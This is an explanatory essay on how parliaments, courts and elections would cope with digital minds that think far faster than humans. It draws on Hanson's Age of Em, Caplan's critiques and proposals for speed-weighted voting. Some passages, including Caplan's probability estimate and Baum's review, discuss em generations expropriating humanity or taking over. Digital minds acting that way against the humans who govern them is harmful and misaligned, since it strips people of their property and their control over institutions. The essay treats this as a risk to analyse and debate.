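# Legislatures, courts and elections that run far slower than the minds they govern

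## Subjective time and the stages of institutional delay

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an emulation ("em" for short), made by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it, or an AI built without copying anyone's brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and researchers dispute whether any current AI has experiences, so claims about societies of digital minds rest on calculation and conjecture.

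Software can run at different speeds, so a digital mind on fast enough hardware could do a week's thinking in ten minutes. Parliaments, courts and elections would still run on calendar time. Law already tends to fall behind the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. But the people now waiting for a law experience time at the same rate as the people writing it, and digital minds might not.

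Subjective time is time as a mind lives through it, measured by how much thinking it does. Calendar time is time as clocks measure it, the same for everyone. Psychologists use "subjective time" a little differently, for how long an interval feels, as *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), a study of whether language models register the passing of time, explains. A dull lecture feels long to a human, but the human does no extra thinking during it. The speed-up factor, k, ignores boredom and counts only thinking. An ordinary human has k = 1, and

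subjective interval = k × calendar interval.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give the same relation: the subjective duration of an experience is clock time multiplied by the speed of computation, so that running a computation in half the time yields the same experience. They offer this tentatively, and it presupposes that experience depends on computation in the first place. (Whether felt duration also matters morally is a separate dispute.)

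| Calendar interval | Subjective interval at k = 10 | Subjective interval at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 hours | about 6 weeks |
| A 30-day comment period | 300 days | about 82 years |
| Six months between two hearings | 5 years | 500 years |
| A four-year term of office | 40 years | 4,000 years |

The formula also works in reverse. To give minds at k = 10 an election every four subjective years, a state would need to hold one about every 146 days. At k = 1,000, it would need one about every 35 hours, or 250 a year.

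A mind's k can change. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy of emulations, or ems, supposes that ems could change speed by changing hardware. He calls an em at k = 1,000 a "kilo-em". When k varies, total subjective time is the sum of the subjective time spent at each speed. A mind that spends one day of a 30-day comment period at k = 1,000 and the other 29 days at k = 1 lives through 1,029 subjective days, a bit under three years, instead of 82 years. A fast mind could therefore slow down and wait, but its rivals might keep running fast and finish the same month with decades of work done.

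### How fast, and whether at all

The usual argument for large values of k compares the speed of computer hardware with that of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and that signals can travel faster in hardware than in nerves by a similar factor. They conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware.

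The weak step is inferring the speed of the mind from the speed of its parts. Each clock cycle does only a little arithmetic, and imitating one neuron may take a great many cycles. Their lower figure leaves some room for this, since they start from a ratio in the millions and defend a floor in the thousands. But nobody has run a humanlike mind at any speed, so k = 1,000 is an engineering guess.

Speed also costs money. Shulman and Bostrom expect the price of a speed-up to rise roughly in proportion to k at first and more steeply near the limits of the technology. Hanson expects the price to stay roughly proportional up to at least a million times human speed. If that is right, a kilo-em pays about a thousand times as much per calendar day as an em at human speed, but about the same per subjective day. Minds with different budgets would then run at different speeds, and no single value of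 k would describe the whole population.

Digital minds may never exist. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about whether and when they will. The respondents were researchers on digital minds, specialists in AI and AI policy, philosophers, social scientists and a few professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly human capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that one will have been created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

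Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The sample's makeup matters because estimates differed between groups. The median probability of arrival by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. However, a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, also found even odds of arrival by 2050. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning. This matters for institutions because such a mind need not share human habits of patience or loyalty.

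No one has shown that any current AI system has subjective time. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious (ScienceAlert, *Is AI Conscious?*, 2026). Seth, Block and Tononi draw on neuroscience to argue that intelligence alone is not enough for experience (*Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, 2026). The neuroscientist Steve Fleming doubts sweeping claims that AI is or is not conscious (*Unconscious by default?*, 2026).

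It is hard to estimate the probability that language models are conscious because theories of consciousness disagree. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with expert judgements on about 200 indicators. They found evidence against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though it was not decisive. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) started from a reading of the evidence favourable to language models and changed only the weights given to different theoretical levels, which lowered the probability of consciousness from 0.793 to 0.099.

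We can say only that a chatbot that writes a page in seconds has a high rate of output; k would apply only if someone experienced those seconds. Asking the chatbot does little to settle whether anyone does. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes a conversation in which a philosopher gets Claude to role-play how an AI might experience time. Claude contrasts the human "river" of time with something else, but the paper cautions that nobody has to take such statements as authentic.

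### Faster minds, more minds, faster technology

Three kinds of acceleration would strain institutions in different ways, but people often confuse them. For example, an agency might open a 30-day comment period on a proposed rule.

- Suppose the rule affects minds at k = 1,000. Each of them waits 82 subjective years for the period to close.
- Suppose it affects a million copies of one mind at human speed. Each waits an ordinary 30 days, but the agency may receive a million comments.
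- Suppose everyone thinks at human speed and nobody has any copies, but technology changes ten times faster than it used to. The wait feels normal and so does the pile of comments, while the industry under regulation goes through what used to be 300 days of change.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that software is so easy to copy that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether they experience anything, so these figures do not measure what Caviola and Saad asked about. Large populations strain any institution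 that allocates things per person, especially votes. Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. It would face this choice even if all those minds ran at k = 1.

Technology can advance faster without fast minds in the sense of k. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI research labour could produce a century of technical progress in a decade while human brains and official schedules remain as slow as they are now. Fast minds also do not guarantee a fast economy. Hanson lists as one of the "myths" about growth the belief that ems would speed it up by running faster. He does expect an em economy to double every few weeks, but mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

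If disputes arise in proportion to subjective time, which is only an assumption, then N minds running at k times human speed, each starting d disputes per subjective year, would file N × k × d cases per calendar year. A thousand minds at k = 1,000 would bring as many cases as a million humans at the same d. Doubling either speed or number would double the caseload, but only speed affects how long a given delay feels to a litigant.

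The difference in speed can also harm the slower humans. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital minds' subjective time as they have in human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At k = 1,000, an upheaval that happened once per hundred subjective years would occur every 36 or 37 days, or about 800 times in an eighty-year human life.

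### Where the calendar time goes

An institution's cycle time is the calendar time from the appearance of a problem to a binding decision on it. It consists of the time taken to notice the problem, deliberate and decide. An account of institutional delay should also include enforcement and review, which come after the decision, because an unenforced decision changes little and a review often starts the next cycle.

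Noticing a problem depends on human attention and on evidence accumulating. People must suffer a harm and complain about it, and an official must see a pattern in the complaints. Faster officials would read the complaints sooner, but they would still have to wait for people to make them.

Human thought limits deliberation more directly than any other stage. People read, argue, draft and change their minds, and nearly all of this would go k times faster if they thought k times faster. Deciding, in the narrow sense, is quick, since a vote takes minutes and a judge can sign an order in seconds. Getting to the vote or the hearing takes months, partly because other business comes first and partly because rules forbid an earlier date.

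Enforcing a decision involves both queues and physical work, such as bailiffs travelling and factories refitting. Enforcement against a mind running on a server might take no longer than changing its permissions. Review includes appeals, which have their own queues and minimum periods, and the slower work of finding out whether a rule worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that institutions usually learn by trial and error on the timescale of human lifetimes. When a rule's effects are in the physical world, faster thinking shortens only part of that process.

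Suppose a case takes 100 days, of which 10 are human thought, 60 are spent in a queue and 30 are compulsory notice. If minds at k = 1,000 replace the judge and the lawyers, the thinking takes about a quarter of an hour. The queue also shrinks, because it consisted of other cases waiting for the same judge, though it returns if fast litigants file cases faster than the new judge decides them. The notice period still takes 30 days, so almost all of the remaining delay is deliberate. A litigant at k = 1,000 experiences those 30 days as about 82 years.

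### What the deliberate slowness protects

A notice period gives people who are not in the room the chance to learn of a proposal and respond to it. A second reading makes a legislature reconsider a bill on a later day, when tempers may have cooled and outsiders have had time to object. Fixed terms let officials make unpopular decisions whose benefits come late, and set a date by which the officials must face the voters. Appeals put the same question to different judges, who may catch a mistake.

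*Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on choosing arguments for deliberative polls, defends procedure more generally. It argues that an assembly, unlike a crowd, has a procedure for turning many voices into a decision, and that people can accept this procedure because it constrains form but not content. It also concedes that the time self-government takes has historically been the main obstacle to it.

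Institutional delay can do concrete harm. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even if so, the rule would explain only about half of the gap. By contrast, the same paper cites Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations and thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the extra days were of some use.

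For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000), 24 hours is two years and nine months of subjective time. When a delay is meant to allow reflection, fast minds could therefore get the same protection in far less calendar time. A 30-day notice period, for example, would shrink to 43 minutes. This works only if everyone entitled to respond is fast, since a human who was away for an hour could miss the whole period. In a mixed population, the slowest party with a right to respond sets the minimum delay, unless that party has a faster representative it trusts.

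Fixed terms are harder to rescale because they are partly meant to give policies time to produce results before voters judge them. Roads, harvests and epidemics run on calendar time. An official at k = 1,000 with an ordinary four-year term would hold office for 4,000 subjective years. If the term were shortened to four subjective years, human voters would have 35 hours, including a night's sleep, to work out what the official had done.

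## Hanson's cities of brain emulations

*The Age of Em*, which Hanson published in 2016 and revised in 2018, is the most detailed account yet of a society whose minds run at different speeds. Hanson, an economist, assumes that brain emulations become cheap and applies standard results from economics and other fields to work out what would follow. He gives each parameter its most likely value or, where it helps the analysis, a simple one, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In his review on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall.

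Most ems in the scenario live in a few dense cities, and the typical speed is k = 1,000. They crowd together because kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of one another. Light needs a ten-thousandth of a second to cover that distance and return, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, about a human reaction time. Every exchange with a capital 1,500 kilometres away would include a pause that felt ten seconds long. Hanson therefore expects city-states to matter more than large nations.

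Since running costs are roughly proportional to speed, an em could in principle run at any k it could pay for. But minds can only converse easily at similar speeds, and Hanson expects speeds to gather in clumps, each about eight times faster than the one below. The clumps next to k = 1,000 would be near 125 and 8,000. If a kilo-em spoke for what it experienced as an hour, a listener in the clump above would experience eight. Managers would run fast and city centres would mostly house fast ems, so speed would mark rank and the clumps would become social classes.

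### An era shorter than a term of office

For most of the book, Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month. He bases this partly on how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass in machines, and partly on how sharply growth sped up when farming and then industry arrived. Extrapolating from earlier eras, he guesses that the age of em would last only a year or two of calendar time. A president with a four-year term could take office before the first cheap em and leave after the em era had ended. If a parliament passed an annual budget at the start of the era, the economy would double twelve times before the budget expired, making it 4,096 times larger.

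For the ems, though, this growth is slow. At k = 1,000, a month is about 83 subjective years, so an economy that doubles monthly grows by less than 1% per subjective year. Today's world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, grows by nearly 5% a year. A legislature of kilo-ems would find it easier to keep up with change than human legislatures do now, and only the institutions that stayed at human speed would fall behind.

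### Fast rulers, spurs and safes

A human ruler can read only so much and has to rely on subordinates who may be disloyal. Hanson thinks ems could loosen both limits, which would make strong central rule more workable than it is among humans.

A ruler at k = 8,000 governing a city at k = 1,000 would live through eight days for each of the citizens' days. The reports would arrive no sooner, but the ruler could study them for longer and consult other fast officials before the citizens had finished their morning. (Whether a slower public could hold such a ruler to account is another matter.)

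To fill posts that require trust, the ruler could use "spurs", copies that an em makes for a short task and that retire or end when it is done. A spur begins with the ruler's memories and loyalties. It could audit a ministry, write its report and end before it had time to build a following. At k = 1,000, a spur would finish one subjective hour of work in 3.6 seconds. But the office would keep nothing of the spur's experience beyond what is in the report. A government full of one person's copies would also share that person's blind spots. Hanson thinks nepotism within a clan, his word for all the copies of one original human, would be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and that ems would need strong policies against it.

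Citizens might still doubt a ruler who wanted an emergency tax and cited secret evidence that a rival city was preparing an attack. Hanson proposes a "safe", a sealed computing environment that lets out a single bit of information.

1. The ruler and a sceptical citizen each make a spur, and both spurs enter the safe.
2. The ruler's spur presents the evidence and the citizen's spur questions it.
3. The citizen's spur answers yes or no to one question: would I support this tax if I knew what I know now?
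4. The safe releases the answer and erases both spurs.

The citizen gets a verdict from someone with the citizen's own judgement, without learning the secret. No human legislature can do this, because a member who attends a secret briefing remembers it afterwards. However, the ruler could forge the evidence, and a spur in a sealed room cannot leave to check it. Elsewhere in the book Hanson supposes that ems sometimes enter simulations they cannot tell from reality, which makes forgery look easy. A citizen who kept asking new questions could also extract the secret, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish among a million possibilities.

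### Markets in place of ministries

Hanson also wants to take some decisions away from officials. In a prediction market, people trade assets whose payoff depends on a future event, and the price serves as a forecast. A decision market compares two such forecasts, one for each option.

Suppose a city is considering a new cooling plant. It first chooses a measure of success, such as an index of city income a month from now, scaled from 0 to 100. Traders then buy and sell two assets. Each pays the value of the index in dollars, but trades in the first are valid only if the city builds the plant, and trades in the second only if it does not. If the first trades at $62 and the second at $57, traders expect the index to be five points higher with the plant, so the city builds it. The exchange then refunds every trade in the second asset. If the index comes out at 60, whoever bought the first asset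 at $62 loses $2 and the seller gains $2.

A trader who thought the plant would lower the index to 50 could sell the first asset at $62 and expect to make $12. If enough traders agreed, the price would fall below $57 and the city would drop the plan. But the exchange would then refund those trades too, so in this simple design traders earn nothing for stopping a bad plan. A kilo-em who trades on next month's income would also wait 83 subjective years for the payoff. The city could use tomorrow's income instead, but then prices would not reflect any harm that took longer to appear.

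Someone must also choose the goal that the markets serve. Hanson suggests that competitive clans and cities might commit themselves to markets that promote profit or long-term influence, and neither goal gives any weight to a slow resident who owns no shares. Alexander reads the book partly as a manifesto. Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems towards the best institutions, and he then describes institutions that include prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades with mixed success. Competition alone is weak support for his forecast, because human firms and states have also competed during those decades without making decision markets standard, though a thousand subjective years of competition among cities might well select for good government.

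Hanson proposes allocating land and utilities by combinatorial auction, in which bidders name a price for a whole package of items. Say a city has two adjoining sites and one spare unit of cooling. Firm X offers 100 for all three and nothing for less. Firm Y offers 60 for the first site alone, and firm Z offers 50 for the second site with the cooling. The auctioneer accepts the set of compatible bids with the highest total, so Y and Z win with a combined 110. If the city had sold the items one at a time, X would have had to bid for the first site without knowing whether it would get the rest.

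Such an auction could replace months of zoning hearings if the auctioneer's computers can handle the number of combinations (20 items make more than a million possible packages). But neighbours, who can object at a hearing for free, would have to back their objections with money in an auction.

Ems would still have politics. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, and he thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate cities and firms, with heavy lobbying and upheaval. A standard example from voting theory shows why coalitions shift. Three equal clans, A, B and C, divide a surplus of 90 by majority vote. A and B first agree to take 45 each. C then offers B 60 and keeps 30, so B and C outvote A. A then offers C an even split of 45 each, which C prefers to 30. Under any division, some pair of clans could do better by making a new deal. Ems could try to restrain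 this by rule, and Hanson considers speed-weighted voting one feasible reform. Without restraint, a coalition that lasted a subjective year at k = 1,000 would fall in under nine hours of calendar time, so a human investor's tax regime could change overnight.

### Law among copies

Hanson thinks some parts of law would become easier. Ems could store an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. To learn what a defendant knew or intended at a given moment, a court could consult a copy from that time, whereas a human court has to infer it from later testimony.

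Police searches would also change. A human detective who reads someone's private letters remembers all of them, which is one reason to require a warrant first. In Hanson's scheme, a police em makes a spur that reads the private data and reports only the violations of law it finds. If the spur then ends, nobody remembers anything else it saw. This protects privacy in any single search, but it also removes a reason not to search everybody. The protection then depends on what the law forbids. If a ruling coalition made criticism a crime, police spurs would report every critic and could truthfully claim to have disclosed nothing else. Citizens would need some way to check that the spurs had ended.

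Hanson lists other changes that a more efficient legal system might adopt, including less prison and more "gambled" lawsuits, in which a small claim becomes a small chance of a large one. A hundred plaintiffs with claims of $1,000 could each accept a 1% chance of suing for $100,000, and on average the court would hear one case instead of a hundred. That would shorten the queue, which was the largest part of the delay in the earlier 100-day case. Markets on court outcomes might shorten it further, since parties who can see the likely verdict have less reason to wait for it. Prison fits the em world badly because a one-year sentence could mean one subjective year or a thousand, depending on which clock measured it and how fast the prison ran its inmates.

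### Humans as retirees

Biological humans cannot earn wages in this world, but they start out owning nearly everything, and anyone whose investments kept pace with the economy would be 4,096 times richer after a year. Hanson expects total human wealth to rise fast while the human share of wealth falls. He compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers rarely kill or rob, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial systems workers depend on. He therefore recommends mixing human and em institutions, so that ems could not easily break the courts that protect humans while keeping their own. Human states would have to arrange this early, since few would hold more than one election during the whole era.

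Alexander suggests that retired ems could be allies for humans. They would run slowly to save money, and like humans they would want the law to protect slow people with savings. He compares them to AARP, the American lobby for older people. But if votes were weighted by speed, slow retirees would have very few, so their influence would have to come from money and from fast ems who expected to retire.

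The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, attacks the retiree argument in a review for Econlib (2016). Suppose that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. Over n generations the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

Caplan puts the result at about 40% per human year, which requires roughly 100 generations a year. At k = 1,000, each generation would last only ten subjective years. With 25-year generations, there would be 40 in a calendar year, and the risk would be 18% after one year and 33% after two. The 0.5% chance per generation is an illustration that nobody has evidence for, but the argument has the same structure with other numbers. To keep the two-year risk below 1%, the chance per generation would have to be below about one in 8,000.

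Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era. Caplan rightly objected in his Econlib rejoinder that this did not show an error in his calculation. Shared courts and markets are a reason to think the risk per generation is low, but Hanson gives no reason to think it is as low as one in 8,000.

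Caplan also complains that the book hardly discusses humans, estimating that it gives them about 2% of its length. Hanson answers that very little happens to them in so short a time. This may be fair about daily life, though Caplan finds it a bizarre thing to say of people who become fabulously rich almost overnight. It is a much weaker claim about government, because humans hold every public office when the era begins, and human law initially determines whether ems may own property, sue or vote.

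### Who would leave the ems unregulated?

Caplan thinks that something as simple as zoning could prevent monthly doubling. Hanson concedes that regulation may delay the start of the em era, but argues that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, so someone eventually would remove them. If two equal cities both doubled monthly, a three-month head start would make one eight times the size of the other. But rivals could foresee that advantage and would have strong reason to stop the city before it started. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

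Caplan replies that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. An economy doubling every month would grow 64-fold while an applicant waited six months for a permit. It could not keep up that pace if its growth depended on such permits. Hanson's growth rate therefore depends on weak regulation, so the assumption is more than a simplification in his model.

In *Hanson's Predictions*, on his site Bet On It, Caplan expects ems to add a few percentage points to annual growth. The em era could then last for decades, and human parliaments would meet many times during it. This would not help the kilo-ems, for whom a human term of office would still last millennia.

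*Liberalism Forever* (2026), a paper on institutions for the far future, defends free markets, with democratic governments correcting market failures. Hanson names some likely failures of the em economy, including ems that run too fast and excessive negotiation costs. On his timetable, a human legislature trying to tax excess speed might not pass the law until the em era had ended.

### Docile ems and human-like ems

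Caplan disagrees with Hanson most about who the ems would be. He expects their makers to copy the most "robot-like" humans and to treat the copies as slaves. He first said that, if so, at least 90% of the book's details are wrong, then lowered this to 80% after checking five pages. Hanson went through the same pages in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable judgements, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be docile. These figures only tally two economists' opinions, but they show how much of the disagreement depends on that assumption. Hanson answers that the most productive people alive are not remotely robot-like, and that Caplan cites no research to the contrary.

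Caplan argues on Econlib that if ems are docile, humans will stay in charge of politics and business. If ems are human-like, he thinks they will probably do terrible things to the first humans they meet. The rulers, coalitions and markets that Hanson describes belong to the second case. The outcome may depend on early human law. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan thinks most people and their legal systems would not see ems as human, so ems would begin as slaves. Hanson doubts this, and his book argues that low em wages would leave little profit in owning slaves.

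Alexander fears that employers could make workers docile more directly. With few regulations and easy access to em brains, they could keep workers on simulated stimulants and control their reward centres. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that breaks and wandering thoughts help people work well, so ordinary workers would outcompete mindless ones. This is a good answer when employers want productivity, but a ruler might willingly give up some productivity for obedience. A safe is also useless if the ruler can alter the citizen whose spur goes into it.

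In *Book Review* (2017), the academic reviewer Seth Baum credits Hanson with a rich baseline for further study but is not persuaded by his case that an em takeover would be good for the world. Alexander doubts that ems will come first and expects a thoroughly inhuman AI instead. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed in 2025 also thought the first digital mind would come from machine learning. Spurs, safes and decision markets could work for such minds, because these mechanisms need only copying, speed and secure hardware. The hope that humans might live as comfortable pensioners has less support in that case, because Hanson bases it partly on the social ties that ems might keep with ordinary humans.

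## Votes weighted by subjective time

The idea of giving faster minds more votes predates Hanson's book. It came up in *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 thread on the forum LessWrong about what would happen to one person, one vote once people could copy themselves. One commenter asked whether an em at k = 10 should get ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of government would feel like 40 years to it. Another replied that if ems can buy speed, this roughly means more power for the rich. A third agreed but doubted that speed would be the cheapest way to turn money into influence.

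A 2016 thread, *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods*, discussed how an uploaded mind could organise its own copies to make the most accurate predictions. One option was "one subjective year, one vote", which would give a copy running twice as fast twice as many votes. A copy that thinks for longer may well predict better, but someone suggested weighting copies by their past accuracy, which serves the same goal more directly. Both schemes give extra votes for competence. Citizens in a public election also disagree about whose interests should prevail, and running faster does not make a citizen better qualified to settle that.

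Hanson thinks that one em, one vote works badly. Counting each vote in proportion to the voter's speed, k, seems feasible to him but would need intrusive monitoring.

### Why one em, one vote works badly

Suppose a clan of ems owns H units of hardware, each of which can run one em at human speed. If running costs are proportional to speed, the clan can run n copies at speed k as long as

nk = H.

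Under a rule of one em, one vote, the clan has n = H/k votes, so it can double its votes by halving its speed. Hanson expects costs to stay proportional to speed down to at least a millionth of human speed. The hardware for one em at human speed could then run a million ems at that slowest speed. Each would have a full vote and would experience a four-year term as about two minutes.

A state could try to ration copies. One commenter in *Ideas wanted* predicted that this would create either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally represses.

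With speed-weighted votes, each copy has k votes and the clan has nk = H votes, however it divides its hardware. Copying no longer pays. More generally, if each em has k to the power a votes, the clan has

n × kᵃ = H × kᵃ⁻¹.

For a clan with H = 10,000, the totals are:

| What the clan runs | a = 0 (one em, one vote) | a = ½ | a = 1 (speed-weighted) | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million ems at k = 1/1,000 | 10,000,000 | about 316,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
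| 10,000 ems at k = 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 ems at k = 1,000 | 10 | about 316 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

The clan gains votes by running many slow copies when a is below 1, and by running a few very fast ones when a is above 1. A square-root rule (a = ½) therefore still rewards a clan for copying, though it might look like a fair compromise between fast and slow voters.

Even a = 1 is neutral only if the cost of running a copy is proportional to its speed. Each copy may also need some hardware, such as storage, that does not depend on its speed. If this fixed cost equals the cost of running one em at human speed, a clan of human-speed copies gets H/2 votes and a clan of kilo-ems gets almost H. Near the limits of the technology, where Shulman and Bostrom expect cost to rise more steeply with speed, the advantage would shift back towards slower minds. To be neutral at every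 speed, a state would have to weight each vote by the cost of the voter's hardware.

That brings back the commenter's worry about the rich, because a clan that owned 1% of the hardware would have 1% of the votes. People already accept something like this in companies, where shareholders usually get one vote per share. Plurality, a book on technology and democracy, lists corporate governance among the uses of voting outside the state. But a shareholder who keeps being outvoted can sell the shares, and leaving a state is much harder.

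Suppose a state has 1,000,000 humans at k = 1 and 2,000 ems at k = 1,000. With equal votes, the ems have 0.2% of the total. With votes weighted by speed, they have 2,000,000 out of 3,000,000, or two thirds. Weighting by the square root of speed would give them about 6%, and weighting by k^a would give them half at a ≈ 0.9.

One em, one vote keeps the humans in charge only if something stops the ems from slowing down and multiplying. The same hardware could run 2,000,000 ems at human speed, and those ems would have two thirds of the votes. Even a brief increase in their numbers might be enough. One contributor to the 2013 thread worried about ems who multiplied just before an election and merged again just after it.

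### What the monitors would have to watch

A state that weighted votes by each voter's speed on election day would be open to a similar trick. An em that normally ran at human speed could rent faster hardware for an hour, run at k = 1,000 and cast 1,000 votes. If cost is proportional to speed, that hour would cost as much as six weeks at human speed.

The state could instead average each voter's speed over the previous four years. The same hour would then raise the em's weight by only about 3%. But the state would need a record of every citizen's speed throughout those years, which would show when each had worked, rested or hurried. Inspectors would also have to check that the hardware was running a mind rather than an empty program, and that two clans were not claiming the same machines.

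One of Hanson's spurs could read the private record and report only the total, much as his police spurs report only crimes. Citizens would still have to trust whoever ran the spur, and a government that wanted to stay in office would have a reason to undercount its opponents.

### Power in proportion to stakes

The best argument for speed-weighted votes comes from a theory about human voters. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests, understood as flourishing rather than money, and strong feelings about an issue are not enough to give someone a stake in it.

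They think equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, which they believe is usually true in general elections. When stakes are plainly unequal, they think equal votes show less respect to the people with most to lose, who must submit to people who hardly care. They also appeal to autonomy, since people have more control over their own lives when they have more say over what affects them most. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because he justified it by claiming that the educated judge better. The same objection would apply to giving fast minds extra votes on the ground that they think more.

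Brighouse and Fleurbaey's third argument is a theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well person i's interests fare under option x, and let f be a concave function, meaning that a given gain counts for less the better off someone already is. In a choice between x and y, give person i a vote of weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

If everyone votes according to their interests, the votes for x add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes for y add up to what the others would lose. So x wins exactly when the sum of f over all persons is higher under x than under y. The option that is better for the group by this standard wins, and the results cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

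Shulman and Bostrom hold that if a digital mind packs thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, subjective time is the correct measure of the well-being it gains from a longer life. Their claim is about welfare, and they do not propose speed-weighted votes. But by that measure, a law that makes every day slightly worse for four years harms a kilo-em for 4,000 subjective years. If a voter's say should be proportional to their stake, the kilo-em should have about a thousand times a human's say.

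The theorem supports weighting votes by subjective time less than it seems to, because its weights change with every pair of options, whereas k stays the same from one ballot to the next. Speed multiplies an em's stake in a rule about working conditions, because a faster em spends more subjective hours under the rule, but not its stake in a one-off tax of a fixed amount. An em may have no stake at all in where a human hospital is built, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey would then give it no vote.

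A concave f could also cancel much of the advantage. Suppose f is the square root and I is well-being over a whole life. A human who goes from 100 to 121 has a vote of weight 1. An em who already has 10,000 and gains 210, ten times as much as the human, has a vote of weight 1.04. (If I measured well-being at each moment, the em could have a much larger weight.)

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, drop this adjustment and weight votes only by how much a decision affects the voter. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different one of them and slightly to the other two. All three proposals fail by two to one when votes are equal, but weighting votes by stakes gives each person the result that matters most to them. This depends on a different person having the largest stake in each proposal.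 If one of the three were a kilo-em with the largest stake in all three, it would win every time.

Angell and Huseby also answer the worry that the rich would gain votes. They say that having more money at stake need not mean having a stronger interest, so a poor community about to lose its traditional land may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. I find this convincing about humans, but it works less well for ems, who can buy subjective time. If more subjective time makes a stake larger, a rich em can buy a larger stake. They could use their other reply, that autonomy matters more for those who have little of it, but this would come close to the adjustment they rejected.

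Goodin and Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same fixed amount of voting power, which each person can spread over the decisions that affect them. In a society whose minds run at different speeds, someone would have to decide whether to allot that amount per calendar year, which gives everyone equal votes, or per subjective year, which weights votes by speed.

### Does a faster mind have more at stake?

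Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, disputes the claim about time. He argues that no plausible account of felt duration gives a reason to think that a pain of fixed intensity and clock duration is worse for someone because it feels longer. He considers minds that run at different speeds as well as humans who are bored or panicking.

On one account, time seems to slow down when your thoughts speed up relative to events around you. Mogensen cites a student whose car lost its steering at 60 miles an hour and who felt that the few seconds before it stopped lasted five minutes. Mogensen argues that a pain is no worse merely because other thoughts pass more quickly alongside it.

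On another account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and a faster mind has more frames per second. But a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it would have no frames to count, so the number of frames cannot be the basic measure of the amount of pain. Mogensen considers rescuing the idea by supposing that we are briefly unconscious between frames and that a faster mind fills the gaps with more experience. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, filling the gaps can multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. For a factor of 1,000, ordinary humans would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of their waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

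Many people find subjective time appealing because of a thought experiment in which researchers record every detail of a woman's neural activity throughout her life. They later run the recording as a simulation twice, once in under an hour and once over decades. If the simulations are conscious, both have the same experiences as the woman, Simone, and it seems odd to say that the quick life contained less happiness. Mogensen thinks that arguing from the fact that the lives are indistinguishable begs the question. He adds that even if the lives are equally good, the reason may be a deeper property they share, such as the same computations, rather than their felt duration.

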